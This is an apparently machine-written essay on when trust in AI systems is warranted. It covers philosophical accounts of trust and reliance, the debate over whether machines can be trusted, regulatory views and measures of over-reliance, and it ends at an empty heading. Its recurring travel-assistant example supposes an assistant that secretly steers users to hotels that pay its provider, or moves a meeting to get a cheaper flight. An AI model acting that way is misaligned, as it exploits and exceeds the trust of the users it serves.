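# When trust in an AI system is warranted, and what governance should require

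## Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system, and to bear the harm if it fails, because they believe it will do what they count on it to do. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it, and the European Commission has published guidelines on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Most of the practical interest is in cases where people trust a system more than it deserves and use it where it fails, or trust it too little and go without sound help.

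Concern about how far people trust computers predates current AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when users of early computer-based decision aids followed advice that was plainly wrong, while operators who discounted information from their control systems contributed to accidents. In the 1990s, researchers on human-computer interaction took up the idea of calibration, the match between how far people trust a system and how far it deserves trust. The review found no single definition of appropriate trust in studies published between 2012 and mid-2022, but several related terms, such as warranted, justified and calibrated trust.

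To keep these terms apart, consider an assistant, built on a language model, that books and pays for a user's travel. The user asks for a flight to Lisbon before a Tuesday meeting and a hotel near the venue, for at most 600 euros. She gives the assistant her calendar, passport details and payment card, and goes back to work. The assistant may confuse two dates or buy a non-refundable fare. It may also favour a hotel chain that has paid the provider, the company that develops or runs the assistant and can change it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a case much like the last, in which a user takes her assistant for a trusted friend while its design steers her towards airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

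### Trusting someone to do something

The traveller trusts the assistant to get her to Lisbon on time and to stay under her limit, but she might not trust it to rearrange her meetings. Philosophers treat trust of this sort as a three-place relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". In Annette Baier's slightly different version, A trusts B with some valued thing C.

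In Baier's version, trust has limits as well as an object. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if the intention is kind, this person is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because the parents handed over the care of their child, not the decoration of their house. Within those limits, the trusted person normally has some discretion. A travel assistant also needs discretion, since nobody wants to specify every seat and connection, but it can exceed its limits as the babysitter did, for instance by moving a meeting to get a cheaper flight.

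According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones argues that the three-place formula leaves out "basal trust", which terror often undermines. Baier herself expected the formula to distort some cases. These problems seem minor for AI systems. The traveller does not need booking software to provide a general feeling of safety among other people, and under the formula anyone who calls a system trustworthy must say what it can be trusted to do.

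Trust also involves vulnerability. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and psychologists similarly define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier adds that the person who trusts is content to remain within the other's power because they believe in the other's goodwill and competence.

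In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) make perceived risk a precondition of trust in an AI system. The user must see that some outcome would be bad for her and that it may or may not happen. In their example, a loan officer who uses an automated credit score trusts it only if she understands that it could be wrong and that a wrong score could lead to a default. Baier, by contrast, allows for unconscious trust, and remarks that people notice trust as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted. Her account fits consumer software better, because many people will give a travel assistant their card details without picturing what could go wrong. A definition that requires awareness of risk excludes these users, who are the most exposed.

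Trust presupposes risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if A had a guarantee that B would do X, A would have no need to trust B. Monitoring has a similar effect, since beyond some threshold, the more A checks and constrains what B does, the less A is trusting B. Manzini and colleagues describe an inverse relation in which users need less trust when they have more evidence for their expectations. A traveller who approves every payment and repeats every fare search herself hardly needs to trust her assistant, but she has also lost most of the reason for having one. The assistant saves her work by making decisions she doesn't check, and those are the decisions for which she has to trust it.

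A spending cap, an independent audit or a right to a refund may make people more willing to use the assistant, largely by reducing how much of the transaction they must take on trust. Describing such policies as "building trust in AI" tends to obscure this.

### Reliance, commitment and confidence

People rely on many things they do not trust. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. She also describes a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who have nowhere else to go may keep buying there, relying on a security guard to frighten poisoners off, long after they have stopped trusting the people around them. Reliance is acting on a prediction of how someone or something will behave, with no view about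 its motives or commitments. Disappointment is a fitting response when that prediction fails, but feeling betrayed is fitting only where there was trust.

Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the "extra factor" in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature. Baier holds that trusting someone means depending on that person's goodwill towards oneself. Critics reply that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and that a confidence trickster depends on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

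Katherine Hawley looked for the extra factor in commitment instead. To trust someone to do something, on her account, is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. In her example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on them, but you have no grounds for complaint on a day when there are none, because your colleague never undertook to feed you. Now suppose that you enjoy eating together, your colleague describes tomorrow's menu, and you say how much you look forward to it. At some point in those conversations a commitment forms, and if your colleague then turns up without lunch, you can reasonably expect an apology.

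On Hawley's account, commitments may be explicit or implicit, welcome or unwelcome, and a role can create them without any promise. A person who keeps a commitment out of habit or fear of a fine, rather than because of the commitment itself, still counts as trustworthy in that respect. In her later book, *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, so a careless promise is a failing even when it is sincere.

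Hawley's account has weak points. If a commitment is only implicit, or is unwanted by the party who has it, knowing about it helps little in predicting what that party will do. Andrew Kirton also offers a counterexample from a shipwreck. An enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusted the navy rescuers to set aside their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. He had trusted them to act against their commitment, which Hawley's definition does not allow for.

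Even so, commitment is a more useful notion than goodwill for commercial AI, because outsiders can often find out what a company committed to do but seldom whether it wishes its customers well. Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine, since it has no goodwill or commitments of its own. Even if they are right, the provider of the travel assistant makes commitments every time it describes the product.

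Confidence is different again, because it rests on external assurances. A patient may know nothing about her doctor's motives and still expect good care, because professional norms, certificates and laws govern what doctors do. Manzini and colleagues, following earlier philosophers, call this "assured reliance". Similarly, the traveller might have no opinion of the provider but hand over her card because a rule obliges the provider to return any money it takes by mistake. Manzini and colleagues also report an argument that such assurances should replace trust wherever one party cannot judge the other's motives, particularly when their aims may conflict. This applies to someone buying travel through a company that may also take money from hotels.

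### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude a person holds towards another party, while trustworthiness is that party's property of deserving trust for a given task. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years with no medical qualification before being convicted of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. Conversely, prejudice about someone's gender, race or social standing can lead people to withhold trust from a person who deserves it.

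Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, because people form impressions of an AI system quickly and from slight cues, much as they do with other people. Engineers can make a system safer and more accurate, but they cannot program the impression it leaves. Everett and colleagues also distinguish the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. Many people say they trust a system but do not use it. Conversely, participants in one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. Surveys of public trust in AI are therefore weak evidence about what people do with it, and even weaker evidence about whether their trust or distrust is warranted.

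### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues offer the most exact account of how trust and trustworthiness should connect. They start from the idea of a contract, adapted from Hawley and from Jonathan Tallant, another philosopher of trust. A contract here is any stated or implied commitment about what a system will do, whether or not it is legally binding. They chose the word partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract.

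The definition deliberately makes trustworthiness relative to a contract. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will cope with simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. It is therefore unhelpful to ask whether a system is trustworthy in general. The contract should also specify the context, since a medical classifier may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on rarer ones. Jacovi and colleagues also discuss a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model is right more often on some kinds of input than on others, a user can depend on it for the inputs it handles better. The explanation does not change the model's overall accuracy, but it gives her a narrower contract that she can sensibly hold the model to.

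On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by asking whether the user's trust would change if someone altered the system's ability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a prediction tool with an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because a large budget tends to pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions correct. If the predictions got worse, a user who trusted the tool because of its interface would still trust it, unlike a user who trusted it because of its performance. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

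The definition distinguishes between two seemingly similar customers of a travel assistant. Both have used it for six months, during which it made no mistakes, and both say they trust it. The first likes its warm, assured manner. The second occasionally checks its bookings against her own searches. If the provider then switches to a cheaper model that misreads dates, the second customer's trust will fall at her next check, while the first customer's will last until a wrong booking disrupts her trip.

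A trustworthy system can therefore receive unwarranted trust, a consequence that Jacovi and colleagues explicitly accept. For those six months, the first customer trusted a system that deserved it and nothing went wrong, but her trust was unwarranted because the system's trustworthiness did not produce it. Trust with the wrong cause gives no protection when a system changes, and providers change these systems often. "Induced trust" is trust produced by something other than trustworthiness, such as a polished interface, flattery or a famous brand.

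Distrust can be warranted in the same sense, when a system's inability to keep a contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust a good outcome, because a user who knows which contracts a system cannot keep can still use it for the others.

Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they need evidence of it. Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches her idea of sound reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour, as when a doctor earns trust through a long history of correct diagnoses. Experts can also vouch for a system to people who could not judge it themselves. All of this evidence must be about the system in use. If a provider replaces a certified model but still displays the old certificate, the trust that the certificate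 produces does not depend on what the new model can do.

The definition sorts trust into warranted and unwarranted, but real users respond to some changes in a system and miss others. The second customer would catch a wrong date but might never notice a gradual three per cent rise in fares. Jacovi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they propose measuring warrant by how much trust changes after an experimenter alters the system. It seems better to treat warrant as a matter of degree.

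The definition is also hard to apply to companies. Jacovi and colleagues limit it to AI systems and call the warrant of trust in a developer "ill-defined". They argue that ability and intention don't guarantee that a person will do what they are trusted to do, since a capable and willing friend may still catch a cold, so sociologists judge trust between people by whether it ended in betrayal. Their reason is fair, but an account that covers only the software is of limited use to someone whose assistant a company can rewrite overnight. We can still ask whether a customer's trust in a provider would fall if the provider's conduct got worse, and this is as useful as asking the same question about the software. Calling trust in a provider warranted in this sense extends the definition beyond what Jacovi and colleagues claim for it.

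### Reasonable trust and deserved trust

The term "justified trust" is ambiguous, which causes trouble in debates about regulation. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is justified because the user's evidence gives her good reason to believe the other party is trustworthy from trust that is justified because that party actually is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between "justified" and "well-grounded" trust. Manzini and colleagues say the second sense is what ultimately matters, but they work mainly with the first because users have only evidence to go on.

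Neither sense is the same as warrant, which concerns causes. The travel assistant can produce most of the combinations.

| Why the user trusts the assistant | How well it works now | Reasonable on her evidence? | Does it deserve her trust? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of bookings that she checked | Well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same six months, followed by a change nobody announced | Badly | Yes | No | No |
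| Its warm manner | Well | No | Yes | No |
| An audit report that, unknown to her, is a forgery | Well | Yes | Yes | No |

In the case of the forged report, the user behaved sensibly and the assistant is good, but the two are unrelated, because the forger would have written the same report about a bad assistant. Users cannot fix this by being more careful. Someone has to ensure that the evidence they receive depends on how the system performs.

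### Five conditions

The literature suggests five conditions for a traveller's trust in such an assistant to be warranted. The assistant must be competent, which means able to do the stated task at a stated rate of success. It must be aligned with the user, which means that what it and its provider pursue fits her interests and values. The provider must keep the assistant competent and aligned after the sale, when it has the power to change both. There must be evidence of all this that people outside the company can check. Finally, someone must answer for failures, and the people harmed must have redress, meaning correction or compensation.

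These five conditions are a synthesis of several sources, and no single author sets them out as a theory. Competence and alignment come from Manzini and colleagues, who apply both conditions to assistants and their developers, and who look for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's practices and third-party governance. Accountability and redress appear among the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and colleagues treat as a list of contracts worth having. Competence, alignment and the provider's conduct bear on whether the assistant deserves trust, and checkable evidence lets users base their trust on whether these are present. Redress is for users who judged well on good evidence and were still let down, such as the traveller who missed her meeting.

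## Can an AI system be trusted at all?

The five conditions apply only if a travel assistant is the kind of thing a person can trust, which many philosophers deny. They agree that a traveller can rely on booking software and that some of it works better than the rest. But they think calling the software trustworthy makes no more sense than calling a ladder honest. If they are right, no AI system can meet a legal requirement to be trustworthy, and trusting the assistant is a mistake however well it works.

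Whether anyone can trust a thing at all differs from whether it deserves trust. A swindler does not deserve trust, but he is the sort of being who could, so his victims can accuse him of betrayal. Philosophers call such beings "trust-apt". Something that is not trust-apt is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

### The category-error argument

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also complained that industry invented the "trustworthy AI" story as marketing. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates the two objections, since companies could misuse the phrase even if it made sense.

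The conceptual objection to trusting AI systems is that a party is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, bears goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or has moral obligations to that person. On this view, AI systems have none of these, so they are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Mark Ryan, an ethicist, defends the premise about what trust requires by reviewing the available accounts of trust, which Freiman says he sorts into three kinds. On affective accounts, the person who trusts believes in the other party's goodwill and expects that goodwill to motivate them. On normative accounts, she also believes the other party ought to act in a certain way, and the other party takes moral responsibility for doing so. On rational accounts, she calculates whether the other party is likely to perform.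 A machine can satisfy only the rational account, and Ryan calls this kind of calculation reliance rather than trust. He wants policymakers to speak of "reliable AI" instead. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes Ryan's paper in *In AI We Trust* and reports his conclusion that the category of trust does not apply to AI and that people should stop talking about trustworthy AI altogether.

Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to show that dependable behaviour is not enough for trustworthiness. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his conduct and plan around it, yet it would be odd to call him trustworthy, because his motive is wrong. An AI system has no motive at all, so performing well presumably doesn't make it trustworthy either.

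The example doesn't fully support Ryan's argument. The employer is untrustworthy partly because he has contempt for the women and would show it as soon as the sanctions lapsed, whereas booking software has no contempt. Philosophers also disagree about whether people like him are trustworthy, and Hawley would judge him only by whether he kept his commitments, whatever his motives. This disagreement matters to regulators, who work largely through sanctions, because if Potter is right, fines can make a company reliable but never trustworthy.

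Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that trust holds between peers. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes her description of AI as a set of techniques for developing software. Only other such techniques could be its peers, and they do not trust anything. But requiring the parties to be peers seems too strict. Small children trust their parents, and patients trust surgeons whose work they could not judge. Bryson could answer that all of these are human beings, but then her argument would depend on their being human rather than peers, and whether trust is confined to humans is the point in dispute.

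Bryson's other argument does not rely on the idea of peers. Large institutions are complicated and have considerable autonomy, yet they keep records of who did what, and carmakers answer for crashes involving the autonomous cars they build. Bryson thinks that companies that develop software should be accountable in the same way, and that nobody has a reason to trust the AI where investigators can trace a failure back to people. Because this argument is about where trust should be placed, it could succeed even if it were possible to trust a machine.

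Fabio Fossa, whose account Donati also sets out, distinguishes people from machines by who sets their goals. People choose their own goals, so they can choose to abandon one that someone else was counting on, and the person they let down can demand a justification. Designers set a machine's goals, so when it fails it has only performed badly. This account fits a thermostat better than an assistant built on a language model, which developers shape through training and which sometimes does things they did not intend. Even so, a system can depart from its designers' purposes without choosing its own, so unintended behavior alone does not amount to betrayal.

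Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, does more than these arguments to explain why it should matter that machines lack these qualities. Al starts from work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson on the purpose of the notions of trust and trustworthiness, which is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities. For this to work, the trusted party must be able to respond to trust. Suppose a friend has agreed to drive you to the airport. Knowing that you have no other way to get there gives her another reason to turn up, so your trust makes you a little safer. Al argues that narrow AI systems, which are built for limited tasks, cannot respond in this way, and that people should therefore trust those who can and who can be held responsible.

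This lets Al answer the common objection that people speak naturally of trusting things that are not human. Freiman cites critics who give a prosthesis, a guide dog and institutions as examples. Al replies that animals and institutions can be responsive to trust, whereas narrow AI systems can't. The prosthesis is harder to fit into Al's account, which seems to imply that its wearer merely relies on it. Some people do feel trust towards machines, but on this account the machines can't respond to it.

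The restriction to narrow systems has become important because current assistants can respond, in a limited sense, to being counted on. If a traveller tells one that a missed connection would cost her a job, it may acknowledge the stakes and check the times again. Jones's definition of a trustworthy person requires more than this. Such a person is competent and would take the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on. The assistant may take the traveller's situation as a reason, or it may only produce what a person with such a reason would say and do. Its replies are poor evidence either way, because developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of people responding to one another's needs.

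The premise that AI systems lack motives and obligations is therefore plausible for existing systems, but not certain. The premise that trust requires them is harder to test. The usual way to test a definition is to try it on clear cases, but the two sides disagree about which cases are clear. Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill will not accept a climber's trust in a rope as a counterexample, because she thinks the climber only relies on the rope.

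### Trusting the people behind the system

One response keeps the strict definition of trust and reinterprets what people say. On this view, a woman who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the people who built it and those responsible for maintaining it. Freiman calls this the anthropocentric view of trust and distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, people only ever trust other people and institutions. In the weak version, they trust the technology too, but on closer inspection they also trust the people and institutions behind it. Neither version attributes human agency to the technology.

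The view suits commercial assistants. If an assistant tells the traveller that it will keep her trip under 600 euros, the provider has in effect told her so through its product. If the assistant then books a hotel because the hotel chain paid to get the booking, she has a complaint against the provider and can make it without first deciding whether software has motives.

One difficulty for the anthropocentric view is that people's attitudes to a system and to its maker can differ. The traveller may consider the provider honest and still refuse to let its assistant change her flights because she has seen it confuse two dates. A defender of the view can answer that she trusts the company to tell the truth but not to write software that handles dates. This answer works in many cases, but it turns a simple observation about a program into an indirect judgement of its engineers.

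A more serious difficulty is identifying who is responsible for the system. An inquiry can usually find out who maintains a bridge, but responsibility for a travel assistant may be split among the company that trained the language model, a smaller firm that built the booking tool, and a platform that supplies the hotel prices. The traveller may not know that two of the three exist, so it is hard to see how she could be trusting them to keep any commitment to her. Without some way of identifying the responsible party, the view describes whom she ought to be able to trust rather than whom she does trust.

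Companies also pose a problem for the strict definition. The standard account confines trust to relations between individuals, and includes groups only on what Freiman calls a generous interpretation. A corporation probably does not bear its customers goodwill in Baier's sense. If it can be trusted because it can make commitments and answer for them, then trust does not require goodwill. Al's requirement of responsiveness avoids this problem, because a company can notice that people depend on it and change its conduct for that reason.

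Rieder, Simon and Wong, whose work Freiman reviews, set out what the anthropocentric view would require in practice. They hold that trust in an AI system is plausible only when it is also placed in human agents. The system must be reliable enough to do what people expect of it, and it must monitor its own limitations and the promises made to those who trust it. It must also take account of those people's interests and values, especially those of the most vulnerable users. Its inner workings and goals must be disclosed, including any financial interests. Disclosing financial interests would reveal the hotel chain's payment, which no test of the assistant's accuracy would detect.

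They think a system could meet all these demands in principle. But they doubt that anyone can sell "trustworthy AI" as a ready-made label, because technical standards alone can hardly satisfy the moral demands, which depend on a political culture in which the public takes part.

### Accounts on which people can trust a machine

Other philosophers reject the assumption that trust in a machine must resemble trust in a person. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that questions about whether a self-driving car is trustworthy plainly have answers, and that we can answer them without first finding out whether the car has a will or a good character. They think people, too, are often content to trust each other without knowing much about the other person's psychology.

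They are also dissatisfied with official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. A list may include safety, fairness and explainability with no explanation of what these have in common or why other properties are left out. It may work for familiar cases but fail in an unfamiliar one.

Hawley's account of trust as a matter of commitment looks like a promising replacement because it makes few psychological demands. Simion and Kelp accept that AI systems do not, strictly speaking, commit to anything, but someone might say that their designs give them commitments. However, a cancer-detection system could be designed so badly that it cannot recognise the simplest tumours. It would do everything its design requires and so break no commitment, yet no sensible doctor would trust it. A self-driving car that refuses every destination also breaks no commitment, because it takes none on, but Simion and Kelp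 think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts journeys and occasionally fails to complete them.

In their own account, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a thing if they have the strongest possible disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it, and less trustworthy the further they fall short. Calling someone trustworthy without qualification means that they come close enough to this maximum, on enough tasks, for the purposes of the conversation. A physician's patients and her hospital's managers may have different tasks in mind, and so may apply different standards to her.

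A machine's obligations come from its functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors and helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart that beats too irregularly to do this is malfunctioning. A diagnostic system acquires the function of finding tumours when people keep using it because it finds them, and it then ought to find them in the same sense that a heart ought to pump blood. Donati points out that this explains why the official lists should vary between systems. A credit-scoring system may need to be explainable so that applicants can learn why they did not get a mortgage. Explainability may matter less in a diagnostic system whose reasoning patients could not follow.

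Simion and Kelp's account runs into difficulty when a system's function does not serve its users. YouTube's recommendation system exists to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and it has a record of recommending conspiracy videos. If every function creates the relevant kind of obligation, the system is highly trustworthy as long as it holds people's attention, which is absurd. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only functions of representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But developers optimise coding tools to produce useful code and have optimised chatbots for fluent conversation. Neither would qualify as trustworthy under the restricted account, so it could not distinguish a dependable coding tool from the recommendation system.

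The account therefore works best in cases like cancer diagnosis, where the system stays in use because it succeeds at what the patient needs. The travel assistant is a mixed case, because it may survive commercially by finding good fares or by steering people towards hotels that pay commission. We cannot infer from its function that it owes the traveller the good fare. That obligation has to come from something else, most obviously what the provider told her.

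Zanotti, Petrolo and Chiffi include the ethical requirements in the notion of trustworthiness. Donati reports that they treat trust between people and trust in AI as two distinct notions with a common core. Both rest on reliability, add an ethical element to it, and offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable. The ethical element may be goodwill or moral obligation between people, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. A system can have these features without motives, so the category-error argument does not apply to their account.

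Skin-cancer detection shows why they want more than reliability. Some detection algorithms perform significantly worse on dark skin, a defect that a good average score can conceal. Someone who agrees with Ryan could reply that such an algorithm is simply unreliable for some patients, and that treating patients fairly is one more thing a system can do reliably or unreliably. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these descriptions, but both sides would reject the algorithm for general use because it performs worse on dark skin.

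C. Thi Nguyen defines trust much more broadly, as relying on something with an unquestioning attitude, having put aside the question of whether it will come through. Climbers trust ropes in this sense, and the traveller trusts her assistant once she stops wondering whether it has the date right. The definition captures something important about how people use software, but it also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear. This removes the contrast between trust and reliance that the example was supposed to illustrate.

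Perhaps the question is which concept of trust would serve people best, an inquiry philosophers call conceptual engineering. Critics of the broad concept fear that people who learn to say they trust an AI system may expect from it what they expect from a person they trust. Freiman warns that they will assign responsibility to systems that cannot bear it, and that this will weaken the social arrangements for holding people accountable. Everett and colleagues report that people's trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance, which suggests that such expectations are already common.

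The main argument for treating machines as trust-apt is that people can then distrust them as well as trust them. Otherwise, people can only decline to rely on them, which leaves someone in a weak position if her bank assesses her with a scoring system she can't avoid. Distrust brings suspicion, vigilance and anger, and when enough people express these, designers may feel obliged to respond. A concept of trust that allows people to distrust machines might therefore protect them better than one under which such distrust is a category error.

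Whether this benefit outweighs the confusion that critics fear is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. The argument also seems to underrate how much easier it is for the bank's customer to distrust the bank, which chose the system and could replace it. Distrust of the machine itself is most useful when people can't identify a responsible organisation.

Donati prefers a middle position, in which trust comes in degrees and sophisticated AI systems stand somewhere between people and inanimate objects. A driverless car may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, while a bookshelf never has to do anything comparable. Donati recognises that grave consequences alone do not set these systems apart, since a landmine kills people and is still an ordinary object. An autonomous weapon differs because it assesses the situation before it engages a target. This difference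 gives developers a duty to build defensible moral judgements into such machines. The category-error argument, however, denies that the machine is itself a party to a moral relationship, and the difference does not show otherwise.

### Trust in both directions

According to Freiman, Margit Sutrop treats trust as two-way communication. The trusted party conveys competence, goodwill and a commitment to do what the trusting person expects, and that person wants the trusted party to prove trustworthy. Reliance, by contrast, runs only one way. Sutrop allows that people might trust a human-like AI directly, but she recommends the word "reliance" for systems designed to carry out specific tasks.

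To take part in a relationship of trust, an AI assistant would have to recognise that a traveller was counting on it, and for what. It would have to undertake the task, keep to that undertaking as circumstances changed, and answer for any failure. Current assistants can produce the right words for the first two. If the traveller asks one to watch fares until Friday, it may say that it will. But the company can replace the model or withdraw the feature before then, so the assistant can't ensure that the fares are still being watched on Thursday. If it fails, it can produce an apology, but any refund comes from the company. A human travel agent also speaks for an employer, but she is personally bound by her promise too. The assistant's promise is better understood as the company's promise.

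Trust might also run from the system to the person. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) treats trust and distrust between people and AI as reciprocal, and considers this a hard problem for regulation. The traveller's assistant acts on her statements that the meeting is on Tuesday and that the payment card is hers. Reliance seems an adequate description, because the system's behaviour depends on her statements being true whether or not it has any attitude towards her. Designers still have to decide how much of what a user says the system should accept, but they can do so without a theory of what it feels.

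If the category-error argument is right, people do not owe a model honesty, because lying to a program does not in itself wrong anyone. A false booking may still wrong the hotel, and using a stolen card certainly wrongs its owner. People might owe models honesty if models turned out to have interests of their own, or to be able to make and receive commitments. Even then, a strict duty of honesty would hinder testing, because testers often learn how a model behaves by placing it in a staged situation that it may treat as real. People would have to weigh honesty towards the model against users' need for evidence about it.

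### What each view asks of a regulator

The three positions direct a regulator's attention to different places.

| View | What people can properly trust | What a regulator would mainly examine |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in machines is a category error | People, and perhaps institutions | How reliable the system is, and the duties of those who build and use it |
| Trust in AI is trust in those behind it | The provider, the designers and those who oversee them | Who they are, what they have promised and what they stand to gain |
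| AI systems can be trustworthy in their own sense | The system as well | Its performance, its fairness and the purpose for which its developers optimise it |

Regulators have to act before philosophers choose between these views. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that "trustworthy AI" remains undefined because the people who use the phrase start from different worldviews. More technical work would not remove this disagreement. Freiman sympathises with critics of the phrase but expects people to keep using it.

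In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) say that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduce it to reliability. To avoid both extremes, they model trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions, and regard an AI system as a complex arrangement embedded in an institution. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, it responds to the morally important facts of the situation in which people use it, and there is public evidence of both. They apply these conditions only to systems that help decide whether an individual qualifies for some benefit or harm. The travel assistant is not such a system, but the three conditions don't seem to depend on that restriction.

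Competence matters on every view of whether AI can be trusted, since even Ryan wants AI to be reliable. Public evidence matters too, because people need it whether they are trusting a system, trusting its provider or merely predicting what the system will do. So does alignment with the user, though some views call it something else. Anyone who prefers to speak of reliability still has to say what the system is reliable at, and a system that reliably sells one chain's hotel rooms is of no use to the traveller. The provider's conduct matters on every view because the provider can change the system. Bryson and Al insist that someone must be accountable when a system fails, and accounts on which people can trust a machine give no reason to excuse its makers.

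A reader who accepts the category-error argument can therefore keep all five conditions by replacing trust in the assistant with reliance on the assistant and trust in its provider. On any view, the traveller has no reason to treat the assistant's warm manner, or its assurance that it has her interests at heart, as evidence that it will get her to Lisbon.

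## How trust is induced, and how to measure whether it is earned

Asking the traveller whether she trusts her assistant does not show whether her trust is warranted, because she would give the same answer whether she trusts it for its good bookings or its warm manner.

### Changing the system and measuring again

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of how much trust is warranted. An experimenter measures how far people trust a system, changes how trustworthy the system is, and then measures their trust again. The experimenter can make the system worse or better, or even replace it with an oracle, which is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

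Suppose two groups of travellers use an assistant that recommends fares, and 90 per cent of its recommendations are sound. Both groups accept 85 per cent of them. An experimenter then secretly lowers the share of sound recommendations to 60 per cent. The first group can see how each booking turned out, while the second sees only a polished interface.

| Group | Acceptance at 90% accuracy | Acceptance at 60% accuracy | Fall in acceptance per point of accuracy lost |
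|---|---|---|---|
| Sees outcomes | 85% | 60% | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 |
| Sees only the interface | 85% | 84% | 1 ÷ 30 = 0.03 |

The two groups were indistinguishable before the change. Afterwards, the first group trusted the assistant much less. The second group still accepted nearly as many recommendations as before, even though the assistant had become far worse, so most of its trust was induced.

A higher ratio is not always better. A traveller who stopped relying on the assistant entirely after the change would score 2.8, but if she could find a sound fare only half the time on her own, and could not tell the assistant's good recommendations from its bad ones, she would do better to keep accepting them all. The ratio shows whether trust depends on performance, but not whether people trust the system by the right amount.

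### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To judge whether a user trusts a system too much or too little, we have to compare her decisions with the correct answers. Her over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that she accepts, and her under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that she rejects. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts 76 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones. She rejected 4 of 80 right answers, so her under-reliance rate is 5 per cent. She accepted 15 of 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance rate is 75 per cent.

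This user accepts 91 answers from a system that gets 80 right, so she seems only slightly too trusting, yet she misses three of every four errors. Overall acceptance rates can mislead even more. A second user who accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. This second user's acceptance rate would match the system's accuracy exactly, although she had no idea which answers were right.

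The two rates also show a problem with using acceptance to measure trust in the three-step test. The user in the example accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 75 per cent of wrong ones. If she keeps to these rates while the system's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, her overall acceptance falls from 93 to 87 per cent, because she sees more wrong answers and rejects a quarter of them. She would score 0.2 on the ratio without changing her opinion of the system. Experimenters should therefore report both rates before and after the change, since a user who had lost trust would probably start rejecting more of the right answers too.

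Measuring either rate requires knowing the right answers, which is possible for trivia questions but much harder for advice about a marriage or a career. A high over-reliance rate also does not show that users were careless, since they may have had no way to check the answers they were given.

### What the three-step test can miss

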